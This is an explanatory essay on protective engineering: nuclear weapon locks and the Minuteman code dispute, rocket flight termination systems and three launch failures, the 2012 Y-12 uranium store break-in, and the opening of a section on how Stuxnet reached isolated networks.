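Disabling a stolen weapon is a much easier engineering problem than building an unbreakable lock, which has to withstand every tool a thief might bring, for as long as the thief keeps the weapon. A lock that disables the weapon only has to detect the attack and do enough damage before the thief reaches the circuits. This approach suits nuclear weapons because they work only if many parts act together precisely, so modest damage in the right place is enough. The owner can also accept the loss of one weapon, because it has others and a factory to repair the damage. Some computers similarly erase secret keys when somebody opens the case. A disabled weapon still contains its nuclear material, so it remains worth guarding.

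If the sensors react too readily, an enemy could disable a weapon from a distance. According to Cotter, the protective structure detects X-rays, which a thief might use to look inside. Nuclear explosions also give off X-rays, and Bellovin notes that military planners have considered using them against incoming warheads. The barrier therefore has to resist deliberate false triggers as well as intruders.

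### How much of this is known

Stein and Feaver reported in 1987 that experts believed someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious in 1976, when he told Congress that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation. Neither statement came with test results, and no thief is known to have tried to defeat the locks. Stevens names a group of "adversary simulation" specialists at Sandia between 1961 and 1981, which suggests that the laboratory had its own people attack the designs, but how often they succeeded is not public.

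Explanations of how the locks work inside are mostly conjecture. Bellovin thinks that Categories A to D resembled the rotors of a wartime cipher machine, completing a circuit only when every rotor was in the right position. According to a popular theory, the code decrypts the timing of the explosion, so the weapon does not contain the information it needs to fire. Bellovin found no evidence for this, though Cotter writes that the coded switch used "cryptological techniques", without explaining them. Bellovin also considers it unlikely that the PALs use public-key cryptography directly, since no known system of that kind works with keys of six or twelve digits. In the late 1980s, engineers built a prototype that used public-key cryptography, but the government never deployed it.

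The 1961 PAL design put the switch in the circuits that arm the weapon, not further along, between the power source and the detonators, as Bellovin had guessed before he obtained the design. He concedes that the actual location makes more sense. One bomb of the period had 92 detonation points, each of which would have needed its own switch, and a bomb is safer if it cannot arm at all. His remaining guesses are careful but could also be wrong.

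### The eight zeros

The Minuteman is a long-range missile based in silos in the United States. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) claims that Strategic Air Command set the locks on these missiles to eight zeros, and that everyone knew the combination. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, according to *Q&A* (Jacobson, 2018). He recalls that the crews' checklist included making sure nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the installation of the locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

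The Air Force denied the story to Congress, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also described a procedure in which crews launch missiles with codes that the launch centres do not store, according to Commonplace Facts (2020).

Blair (2015) answered with military documents. In the June 1973 Minuteman manual, the eight code wheels on the launch panel were normally set to 00000000. The crew unlocked the missiles by turning a switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual has such a step. According to SAC's official history for 1977, SAC made the change because it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. It removed the unlock code from the launch centre and arranged to send it with the launch order.

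These documents support Blair's main point that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, and afterwards it needed a code from outside. His account of the zeros is less certain. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to another panel, so the zeros may have been only the position of the wheels, with the real code stored in the equipment. If so, the Air Force's denial was literally true but misleading.

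It is also unclear when the practice began. Press reports, which Congress asked about, dated the zeros from 1962, but the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that the Pentagon was still postponing a decision on PALs for the Minuteman the following year. Blair's claim that SAC chose the zeros to get around a safeguard rests mainly on his own testimony. Bellovin finds the zeros unsurprising, since the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent the use of its weapons. Blair's 2004 note implies that his warnings about terrorists led to the change in 1977, whereas the official history attributes it to the new sleeping arrangements. The code was partly a replacement for the two-person rule, which Blair says sleeping crews had been breaking all along.

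Bellovin's main objection is that Blair confuses PALs with use control systems. A PAL is inside the weapon, while a use control system governs the missile or aircraft that carries it. A Minuteman's launch code, whatever it was, would not have protected a warhead removed from the missile. The zeros are therefore no evidence that the PALs on bombs in Europe were worthless. They do show that a lock cannot restrain people who already have the code. Wiesner had described this possibility in 1962, when he reassured Kennedy that commanders could always give the code to the American officer guarding the weapon. He wrote that this would restore the readiness and level of control that existed before PALs.

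### Missing locks and missing codes

Installation took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the US commander there to destroy the missiles if that was the only way to prevent a launch without the president's permission. In 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, the defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to take the weapons. Bellovin, who takes this account from a memoir by the former official Thomas Reed, writes that full deployment took two more years. Even in 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

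The programme also had deliberate gaps. Wiesner's plan had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile too small for the available hardware, even though troops might carry it close to the enemy. The B-1 bomber had no equipment for operating its bombs' PALs from the cockpit, apparently to save money. Crews on alert therefore took off with the PALs already unlocked, and a separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented them from using the bombs until they received an authorisation code.

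Most Navy weapons had no active PAL at sea, although Kennedy's order had included the bombs of carrier aircraft in European waters. Thieves and foreign troops have little chance of reaching a weapon on a ship, and a submerged submarine is hard to contact by radio. The Navy instead relied on procedure, requiring several keys and most of the crew to launch a submarine's missiles. By 1997 it had added a use control system to its missile submarines. The Soviet Union also preferred to rely on people when the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971. Reed describes its method as "people watching people who watched still other people".

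Wiesner did not expect PALs themselves to make weapons less reliable, but he acknowledged that a weapon would be useless if its code did not arrive from headquarters. Its owners therefore have to decide how many people should hold the codes. The lock is ineffective if too many people have them, but if too few do, an enemy can paralyse the force by killing them or cutting their communications. Cotter writes that the planners gave high priority to keeping the force usable after an attack. According to Bellovin, fairly many people hold PAL codes, though not the commanders of individual weapons. Some air bases keep encrypted copies, which are among the first things the staff must destroy in an emergency.

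The protection is weakest in wartime. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that US controls focus on the period before the president authorises any use of nuclear weapons. It argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that tight control does not allow.

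## Destroying a rocket that leaves its course

A locked nuclear weapon is safe if left alone, but if a rocket turns towards a town after take-off, a person or an automatic system has to end the flight within seconds. Many rockets carry explosives for this purpose. If these went off by accident, they could kill people on the launch pad or destroy a sound rocket and its cargo in flight. A flight termination system therefore has its own always/never problem, because it must always work when a rocket has to be destroyed and never go off otherwise.

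Two sets of US requirements describe how to build a flight termination system. The rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The engineering details are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319, which the military test ranges developed with the FAA, NASA and the Department of Energy.

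How reliable the system must be depends on how much harm the rocket could do. The FAA measures this harm by the number of public casualties expected if a particular failure happens. If that number is above 0.01, the rocket needs a highly reliable system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough, and the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft for public comment, covers this range. At 0.001 or below, a rocket can fly without a system. Like Walske's limit for nuclear accidents, this measure assumes the failure has happened. A separate limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch accounts for how likely each failure is.

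### From tracking to destruction

The operator first tracks the rocket, measuring its position and velocity in real time and predicting where it or its debris would land. An older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Support systems* (2012), required two independent tracking sources, at least one of them independent of the rocket's guidance. A guidance system that miscalculates the rocket's position steers it off course and also reports the wrong position to the operator, so relying on that system alone would create a common-cause failure.

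Before launch, analysts map the lines that the rocket's predicted impact point must not cross. If it crosses one, the flight must end. The lines must leave room for wind, the spread of debris and the delay between the crossing and the explosion. If the predicted impact point moves at 3 kilometres per second and the delay is four seconds, the line must lie at least 12 kilometres short of the area it protects.

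The eCFR also requires the flight to end, even if no town is nearby, when the rocket can no longer achieve a useful mission and flying on would increase the risk to the public. The flight must also end if the rocket is approaching a condition likely to disable the termination system and could cross a limit by flying on. But analysts must avoid limits under which ending the flight would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket continue, because an explosion over a populated area showers it with debris.

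If a person decides to end the flight, the command travels by radio. Because the rocket may be tumbling by then, the signal has to be about 16 times as strong as the receiver needs over 95 per cent of the directions around the rocket. The receiver accepts a command to terminate only after a separate command to arm. In an older type of receiver, each command is a different pair of tones. Noise is unlikely to produce both pairs in the right order, but an opponent with a transmitter could copy them, so newer systems use encrypted digital messages.

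The equipment on the rocket comes in two sets, or "legs", either of which can end the flight. The Range Commanders Council requires each leg to have its own power source, cables and connectors. Designers place the two legs as far apart as they can, for instance on opposite sides of the rocket, and mount the components in different orientations where possible, so that one shock or piece of shrapnel is less likely to disable both. The legs may share passive parts, such as an antenna. The system must also work independently of the rest of the rocket, which may have failed.

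A safe-and-arm device sits between the electronics and the explosives. In the safe position, it blocks the explosive path with a mechanical barrier or cuts power to the firing circuit. Crews normally arm it before they arm the engines' ignition circuits. On rockets that start moving before their engines light, such as missiles dropped from aircraft, an interlock prevents ignition unless both arming devices are armed. Unlike the interlocks described so far, this one requires a dangerous system to be armed.

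The final step depends on the propellant. Nobody can switch off a burning solid-fuel motor, so the charges break open its case to release the pressure. On the Space Shuttle's boosters, a charge cut the case along 70 per cent of its length. On a liquid-fuelled rocket, the system can shut the valves that feed the engines, rupture the tanks to disperse the propellant, or do both, but it must not detonate the propellant. If a stage breaks away by accident and has no complete radio-command system of its own, a sensor detects the separation and ends that stage's flight automatically.

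Some rockets carry no destruct charges and rely on shutting down the engines. The standard permits this if the danger from the intact rocket hitting the ground or sea is acceptable. Isar Aerospace's Spectrum lost control within half a minute of taking off from northern Norway on 30 March 2025. Its system cut the engines, and the rocket fell into the sea beside the launch site and exploded. Shutdown is suitable for launches from a remote coast, but a rocket falling on a city with a full tank of propellant would be worse than scattered debris.

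### A person or a computer

For decades, a range safety officer watched the tracking displays and decided whether to send the destruct command. When the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, its two solid-fuel boosters flew out of the fireball under their own power, and the officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. An officer can weigh evidence that no rule covers, but needs time to do so and depends on ground stations and a working radio link.

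An autonomous system carries the limits on board, compares them with its own tracking data and destroys the rocket if it crosses them. It doesn't wait for a command, so it still works if the rocket has lost contact with the ground. It also reacts faster, so the limits can be closer to the areas they protect. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with such a system as its primary means of termination in February 2017, and several other rockets have since adopted one.

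The Range Commanders Council still treats replacing the radio command with an autonomous system as an exception that needs approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The autonomous system must have at least two adequate and independent tracking sources, and the standard suggests that no gap in their data should exceed three seconds. It must also have no credible software flaw that could disable both of its redundant legs at once. This is hard to achieve because two computers running the same program share all its flaws, as the Therac-25's software checks did.

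The standard addresses this problem mostly with rules for developing the software. It also suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if a processor stops working normally. This circuit would catch a crashed computer, but not one that runs perfectly and applies a bad limit.

Whether a person or a computer decides matters less than it may seem, because the officer usually follows written rules too. The limits, the tracking data and the assumptions behind them come from the same kinds of analysis in both cases. The computer removes the delay, along with the chance that somebody will notice that a rule makes no sense in the circumstances.

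### Reliability that nobody can test

Section 450.145 of the eCFR requires highly reliable systems to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, and RCC 319 sets the same figure. This means that a system should fail less than once in 1,000 uses, and that the evidence must be strong enough that an estimate made this way would be too optimistic at most one time in 20.

Suppose engineers tried to show this by trials alone. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The engineers need enough trials to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

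0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They would therefore need 2,995 successes without a failure. One failure would raise the number to more than 4,700. Each full trial would use up a set of explosives, and a realistic one would use up a rocket. Ordinary launches cannot replace these trials, because a flight in which the system rightly does nothing is evidence that it does not fire by mistake, but provides little evidence about whether it would fire when needed.

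If the two redundant legs are identical and fail independently, each may fail about once in 32 times, because 1/32 × 1/32 is roughly the limit of one in 1,000. Engineers could show that with 94 successful trials of one leg, 2,901 fewer than they would otherwise need. But those trials do not test whether the legs fail independently. If a tenth of each leg's failures come from a shared cause, the common-cause formula gives a failure rate for the pair of about 0.004, four times the limit.

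The Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met, without asking for either number, if the system complies with the standard's design rules, its components pass the prescribed tests and the whole system passes a check before flight. The two main kinds of component test are acceptance and qualification. In acceptance testing, engineers look for manufacturing defects in the units that will fly. In qualification testing, they take other units of the same design, which never fly, and expose them to conditions harsher than any they expect in flight.

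One of the standard's examples is a component that will fly ten times, with 20 seconds of strong vibration on each flight. Its qualification test lasts 230 seconds in each of three directions, at twice the vibration level. Passing this test is good evidence against cracked joints and loose parts, which vibration makes worse, and it is stronger evidence than surviving one ordinary flight. The test doesn't show whether the limit line is correct or the charge is the right size.

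Analysis has to cover the rest, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required operators to look for single points of failure and "sneak circuits", unintended electrical paths that can activate or block a function, and to include their effects in the reliability estimate. The 0.999 figure, like Sandia's one-in-a-million figure, is a design target that nobody has measured for a complete system.

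The lower tier's reliability would be much easier to establish through trials. The FAA draft sets it at 0.900 with the same confidence, which would take only 29 successes in a row to demonstrate. Even for this tier, the FAA would accept compliance with the circular's design and test requirements instead of such trials.

### Three launches that went wrong in different ways

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, took off from Texas for the first time on 20 April 2023. It lost several engines, then lost control and began to tumble. According to SpaceX, the autonomous system issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected. The rocket nevertheless stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, by the estimate of Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. The rocket was over the Gulf of Mexico, and the falling debris hurt nobody.

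Everything from the tracking to the detonators worked, but the explosion did not break up the rocket fast enough, because engineers had wrongly predicted how a very large steel rocket would break up. Having two legs does not protect against this kind of fault, since both set off charges that the same engineers had judged sufficient. Component tests would not have revealed it either, since each charge did what its makers intended.

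SpaceX strengthened the system and requalified it. The FAA closed its investigation in September 2023 with a list of 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. On the second flight, that November, a fire on the upper stage cut communication between its computers, and its engines shut down. The termination system then destroyed the stage.

On the seventh flight, on 16 January 2025, SpaceX lost communication with the upper stage after a fire, and the stage broke up about three minutes later. The company concluded from its data that the termination system had triggered by itself and that the stage broke up as designed. A radio command might not have reached the stage, which is an argument for letting the onboard system decide. Termination limits where debris falls but does not prevent it. Debris from this flight fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands,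 and air traffic controllers diverted aircraft to avoid it.

The opposite mistake occurred on the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after take-off, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, the range safety officials lost reliable tracking data and ended the flight. Rocket Lab's own equipment showed the rocket was on course and performing as planned. The company traced the problem to a contractor's device on the ground, which translated radio signals into the data the officials used. The contractor had not switched on the device's error correction, so the position data arrived corrupted.

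The officials had followed their procedure, which was reasonable because, without trustworthy position data, a display cannot show whether a rocket is healthy or heading for land. The eCFR now contains a similar rule, which requires termination if the tracking data are invalid and further flight could cross a limit. The weakness was that one wrong setting on the ground could make a sound rocket look lost while correct data existed elsewhere. Duplicated equipment on board could not prevent this, because the equipment worked correctly and the mistake was in the order it received.

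In the third case a computer made the decision. Kairos, a small solid-fuelled rocket built by the Japanese company Space One, exploded about five seconds after its first take-off on 13 March 2024, with a government satellite on board. Investigators found that the first-stage motor had accelerated the rocket slightly less than expected, because engineers had overestimated by a few per cent how fast its propellant would burn. The rocket's speed fell below the lower limit set in the autonomous system, so the system destroyed it.

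Space One found no broken equipment. The sensors and the computer worked correctly, but the computer's speed limit was based on a wrong prediction. Such predictions are least reliable on a first flight, so that is when narrow limits are most likely to destroy a sound rocket. An officer watching the rocket climb straight up might have waited a few seconds longer, though after only five seconds an officer might not have reacted at all. On the second flight, in December 2024, Kairos did leave its course after a fault in the mechanism that steers its nozzle, and the system destroyed it over the sea.

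### Either sensor, or both

The Starship, Electron and Kairos cases involve two different errors, leaving an errant rocket flying and destroying a sound one. A designer who adds a second sensor has to decide whether either sensor alone can trigger destruction or both must detect a fault. The first option makes a missed fault less likely but a false trigger more likely, and the second does the reverse.

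Let m be the chance that a sensor misses a real emergency, and f the chance that it reports one during a normal flight. If either sensor may trigger the system, both must miss for the emergency to go unnoticed, while one false report is enough to destroy a sound rocket:

P(miss) = m² and P(false trigger) = 1 − (1−f)² ≈ 2f

If both must agree, the formulas change places:

P(miss) = 1 − (1−m)² ≈ 2m and P(false trigger) = f²

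The table shows results for 10,000 hypothetical launches, of which 200 go off course, with sensors that fail independently and m = f = 0.01. Real sensors should be much better than this, but the pattern would be the same.

| Rule | Misses per emergency | False triggers per normal flight | Errant rockets missed | Sound rockets destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 2 | 98 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.02 | 195 |
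| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.06 | 3 |

Letting either sensor trigger destruction stops almost every errant rocket but also destroys 195 sound ones. Requiring both sensors to agree saves nearly all of those 195 but lets four errant rockets through. The better rule depends on what an errant rocket would hit. Near a city, one that gets through could do more harm than the loss of 195 sound rockets, while over an empty ocean, saving the sound rockets matters more. The same choice arises for any device that destroys what it guards, including those proposed for AI hardware.

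Requiring any two of three sensors to agree makes both errors rare. The third sensor adds weight, wiring and testing, and the benefit again depends on the sensors failing independently. Voting would not have saved Kairos, because three perfect speed sensors would all have measured a speed below the limit. A second, independent source of tracking data might have helped Electron if the rules had let the officials rely on it.

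RCC 319 uses both kinds of vote in the same rocket. For a deliberate command, either leg is enough, which keeps misses rare. The legs may also contain a fail-safe circuit that ends the flight if its own leg loses power or radio contact. "Fail-safe" here means that a broken part destroys the rocket, because a rocket that has stopped flying is harmless to the public. The circuit must act while enough power remains. In one of the standard's examples, a computer can survive a power loss of one millisecond, so the circuit must fire after half a millisecond.

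If each fail-safe circuit could act alone, one loose wire could destroy a working rocket. The Range Commanders Council therefore allows designers to connect the two circuits. While a leg is working, its circuit sends the other an inhibiting signal, so the circuits fire only when both legs have lost power or contact. This reduces safety only slightly, because a working leg can still receive a command to terminate the flight. The standard also forbids the fail-safe circuits from blocking that command.

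The rules leave much of the risk of false triggers to the rocket's owner, because the owner bears the loss. A design in which a single fault can destroy a sound rocket may be acceptable if the owner formally accepts the risk to the mission and shows that people and property remain protected. The FAA draft defines reliability as both terminating when required and not terminating a sound vehicle, so false triggers count as failures. But a single figure for both does not show how a designer has balanced them.

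### Inhibits against an explosion on the ground

Before launch, no rocket is heading for a town, so the system cannot fail to fire when needed, but a false trigger could kill the people working beside the explosives. It therefore makes sense to require a unanimous vote before anything fires.

NASA applies this idea to any dangerous function, such as firing an explosive or opening a thruster valve. An inhibit is a physical break between a source of energy and the thing it would set off, such as an open switch between a battery and a detonator. NASA's safety requirements for Space Shuttle payloads demanded at least three independent inhibits where accidental operation could kill someone or destroy the Shuttle, and two for less severe hazards. With three, any combination of two failures or human errors still leaves one break in the circuit.

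NASA's rule counts inhibits as independent only if no single failure or event can remove more than one. Three switches that close on the same computer output would therefore count as one. The rule doesn't require failure probabilities, which makes it easier to check than a limit such as one in a million. An engineer can use a circuit diagram to work out what would happen if each pair of parts failed. However, this check is reliable only if the diagram matches the actual circuit, as the burned circuit boards at Sandia showed.

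For an autonomous termination system with hazardous charges, the Range Commanders Council likewise requires at least three inhibits during normal work on the rocket. The computer and the firing circuit have separate power inputs, which ground equipment switches separately, so engineers can test the computer while the firing circuit has no power. A proper test has to simulate the rocket flying off course, so they feed the computer false satellite-navigation signals and check that it issues the command to fire. They check for stray electricity before they attach the explosives, and make the final electrical connections as late in the countdown as possible.

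Any inhibit still in place after take-off would stop the destruct system from working. Crews therefore remove the inhibits in sequence before launch and confirm through sensors that each arming device has moved to "armed". If a device sticks, the countdown stops, which delays the launch but avoids putting a rocket in the air that nobody can destroy. After take-off, the system may disarm itself only when two different measurements, such as flight time and acceleration, meet preset criteria, and the stage is in orbit or can no longer reach a populated area.

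## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium store

A guarded building's barriers have to work every night for decades, but the building can stay in use for months while one of them is broken. A rocket, by contrast, stays on the ground if a final check fails.

At about 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, three peace protesters reached the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, a store of weapons-grade uranium at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them was Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. They hung banners, splashed blood and painted messages on the building. Gregory Friedman, the Energy Department's inspector general, called Y-12 "the Fort Knox of the Department". Much of what is public about that night comes from his office's report, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

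### What each barrier did

Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, described the layout in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the transcript of a hearing held that September. The table lists the barriers from the outside in.

| Barrier | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outer fence on a ridge | Marks the boundary; has no sensors | The protesters got through unnoticed |
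| Three fences with sensors | Detect intruders and slow them | Alarms went off, and the protesters cut all three fences |
| Cameras | Show what set off an alarm | One was out of order; another showed the protesters, but its operator missed them |
| Guards in the building | Check the area by eye | One silenced an alarm without looking outside |
| Patrol | Stops intruders | The first officer noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender |
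| Outer wall | Keeps intruders out | The protesters hammered on it but did not get in |
| Inner layers | Protect the uranium itself | The protesters did not reach them |

The sensors worked, and the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. Instead, a guard at a post beside the point of entry used a movable camera while two of the protesters, already through the first sensor fence, were cutting the next. The rules allowed only fixed cameras for checking alarms, partly because an intruder can see where a movable camera is pointing and stay out of its view.

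When the protesters began hitting the wall with a hammer, officers assumed they were maintenance workers, who the officers said often came at night without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call, then let the protesters wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor finally secured the scene, and the site went into lockdown.

Fences cannot stop an intruder with bolt cutters, but they can gain time for the guards. Let a be the time the guards take to recognise a real intrusion, r the time they take to arrive, and d the time the intruders need to get through the remaining barriers. The guards arrive in time only if

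a + r < d

Poneman said that guards should have been there within one or two minutes. The actual times are classified. Another fence would make d a little longer, but that doesn't help if the guards ignore the alarm, because a then has no upper limit.

The protesters never entered the building, and Poneman told the committee that there were "many, many layers" between the outermost security fence and the uranium. The break-in is therefore no evidence that a thief could have taken any uranium. But armed attackers could have used the same delay to start breaking through the wall, and the inner layers would have had to hold them off with little warning. Better guarding would also have put the protesters in danger. Sharpshooters told Friedman's investigators that they might have shot the protesters if they had a clear view.

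### Why the barriers failed together

Animals set off the sensors so often that, according to Friedman, the guards had become "numb" to the alarms. Alarm fatigue of this kind also affected the Therac-25's operators. At a later hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), Jim Cooper, a congressman from Tennessee, spoke of "hundreds of false alarms a day". However, the inspector general's public report gives no number.

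Suppose there were 200 false alarms a day and one real intruder every 20 years. Only about one alarm in 1.5 million would be real, and a guard who dismissed them all would almost always be right. At five minutes each, checking every alarm in person would take a guard nearly 17 hours a day.

A fixed camera covering the point of entry had been out of order for about six months. With a working camera, a guard could have checked an alarm on a screen in seconds. Instead, somebody had to go and look, so every false alarm took longer to check.

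The Energy Department required staff to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", so their repair could wait. Pantex, a related plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. Glenn Podonsky, the department's security chief, testified that one of two failed cameras took 24 hours to fix and the other only needed a circuit breaker reset. Friedman suspected that the second fault was more complicated.

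Another detection feature had stopped working, and nobody knew for how long, because routine tests checked only that the device sent a signal. The DOE Office of Inspector General judged that this feature would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the sensor zone.

Repairs at Y-12 fell behind partly because the maintenance crews also had to install the equipment for an $85 million security upgrade, without any extra staff. The new and old barriers depended on the same few people, which gave them a common cause of failure. Each added device also needs testing and repair for as long as it is in use, which the purchase price does not cover.

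Responsibility was also divided between two contractors. One ran the plant, including its cameras and sensors, and the other employed the guards. The guards' company raised many concerns about the upgrade and recommended delaying parts of it. The plant contractor's project manager put off dealing with many of these concerns, reasoning that they did not affect the protection of the uranium itself. Guards coming on duty were not told which equipment was broken, and often found out when they tried to use it.

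Federal officials knew about the backlog but believed they could not intervene as long as the contractor had a "compensatory measure" in place, such as sending a guard to look when a camera was out. Some of these stopgaps were at risk of becoming permanent. They were also poor substitutes, because they relied on guards to take each alarm seriously, and the guards had already stopped doing so because of the false alarms. This arrangement would have broken the nuclear industry's rule that having spare layers does not justify operating with one missing.

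Supervision had the same weakness. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons plants, rated Y-12 highly on the basis of quarterly reports from its site office, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. All three levels of checking therefore depended on information from the contractors. In May 2012 a separate assessment correctly found that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders, but it did not cover how the guards would respond.

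### Sagan's case against adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. He argued that leaders need to be seen doing something after a disaster, and that adding guards is the simplest response even when nobody is sure what went wrong. He described three ways extra protection can backfire: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

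Adding guards makes it harder for outsiders to get in, but it can also introduce a common-cause failure (also called a common-mode error), because one corrupt guard may be able to let thieves past several barriers at once. If one guard in 10,000 would do so, a force of 400 has about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one, and a force of 4,000, roughly the size of the Energy Department's, has a 33 per cent chance.

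Social shirking means that people do less when they expect others to do the job. Suppose a lone guard checks 90 per cent of alarms and so misses one intruder in ten. If a second guard joins and each then checks only 60 per cent, the chance that both miss an intruder is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, which is worse than the lone guard's 10 per cent.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because one feels protected. This may have happened twice at Y-12. The NNSA abandoned an extra delaying barrier before the uranium building was finished in 2008, and one official defended the decision by pointing to the building's own security features. Others said the reason was money. In December 2011 the agency told the site to plan for less security spending, partly because of new technology. The guards' company ended its nightly interior patrols, and at least one camera was broken for much of the time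 after that.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas by simulating a simple security system as it gained more guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often real sites have the problem, because its author chooses how the guards behave.

Y-12 is good evidence for common causes and weaker evidence for the other two effects. The guards who failed to check properly may have been relying on each other, or they may have assumed that the alarm was false. The case also does not show that fewer barriers would have been safer, since the DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that the abandoned barrier would have hindered the protesters and might have stopped them. Sagan's argument is more convincing as a warning that another layer may add little, or do harm, if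 nobody changes how people use the existing ones.

### Independence, ownership and testing

The natural reply to Sagan is that these effects depend on how people run the barriers. In the example with two guards, suppose each has to check every alarm separately and take responsibility for the result. If each still catches 90 per cent of intruders and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one intruder in 100, compared with one in ten for a single guard.

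Alarm fatigue is also avoidable. Cory Gardner, a congressman from Colorado, described visiting an Air Force base where guards checked every alarm from the missile sites, including those set off by tumbleweed. This is modest evidence, since the guards knew they had a visitor. The Air Force also had a serious lapse in 2007, when a bomber mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to another base and nobody reported them missing for 36 hours. Managers at Y-12 greatly reduced false alarms within weeks of the break-in, so they could probably have done so earlier.

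It was harder to assign clear responsibility for security. Sandra Finan, an Air Force general who reviewed the NNSA's security organisation, blamed a policy known as "eyes-on/hands-off". Federal staff could watch the contractors but felt unable to tell them what to do, and even let them choose the scenarios for their own tests. After the break-in, the Energy Department put the guards under the plant contractor, so one organisation was responsible for both the alarms and the response to them. This removes a gap between two companies, but it makes outside checks more important because a single management can now neglect both.

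The case for independent testing is strong. In 2008 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the federal managers on site both gave the laboratory's physical security a passing mark. When a separate office of the Energy Department tested the laboratory, it gave the guard force the lowest possible rating, according to the chairman of the September 2012 hearing.

However, security tests can easily lose their independence. In 2004 the inspector general found that two Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios in advance. After the 2012 break-in, an inspector at the site found a copy of the next day's test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to a follow-up review by the DOE Office of Inspector General. The questions had circulated widely among the guards, according to AP's *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. The department rewrote the test and introduced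 exercises with little or no notice.

Podonsky's office found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008. The site corrected them in 2009, but Podonsky believed the improvements deteriorated over the next two years. He said the break-in might not have happened if they had lasted.

### The bill

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Cooper put the annual cost of protection across the Energy Department at about $1 billion, including about $700 million for guards. If Podonsky's inspectors were right about the tripped circuit breaker, the camera would have cost almost nothing to fix.

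After the break-in, Y-12 added fortifications and patrols and gave its whole workforce security training, and the guards' company cancelled plans to cut 70 jobs. Y-12 also suspended nuclear operations until it had completed retraining and other changes. The inspector general's report doesn't give a total cost for these measures. The Energy Department dismissed the guards' company and chose a new contractor to run the plant.

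Keeping the improvements in place is the larger burden. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Diana DeGette, a congresswoman who had followed these sites for years, described a recurring cycle. An incident brings a vigorous response, but after a quiet period the laboratories complain about paperwork and officials relax the rules until the next incident. Equipment wears out even sooner, and one of the cameras that Y-12 repaired after the break-in failed again within days.

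## How malicious software reached isolated networks

The barriers at Y-12 failed largely because of how people operated them. An airgap also depends on people, because malicious software can travel with the data they carry across it.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program written to sabotage industrial equipment, almost certainly at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs from the rest. Small industrial computers called controllers run the machinery.

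### Across the gap at Natanz

Albright, Brannan and Walrond report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. Iran has never let inspectors see the equipment closely enough to identify the controllers, so outsiders have had to infer the rest of the setup from Stuxnet's code and from how such plants usually work. The security company Symantec explains in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that engineers often program controllers from ordinary Windows computers that are not connected to the internet or even to the site's internal network. If Natanz followed this practice, an attacker would have had to cross two gaps, one around the plant and one around the programming computers.

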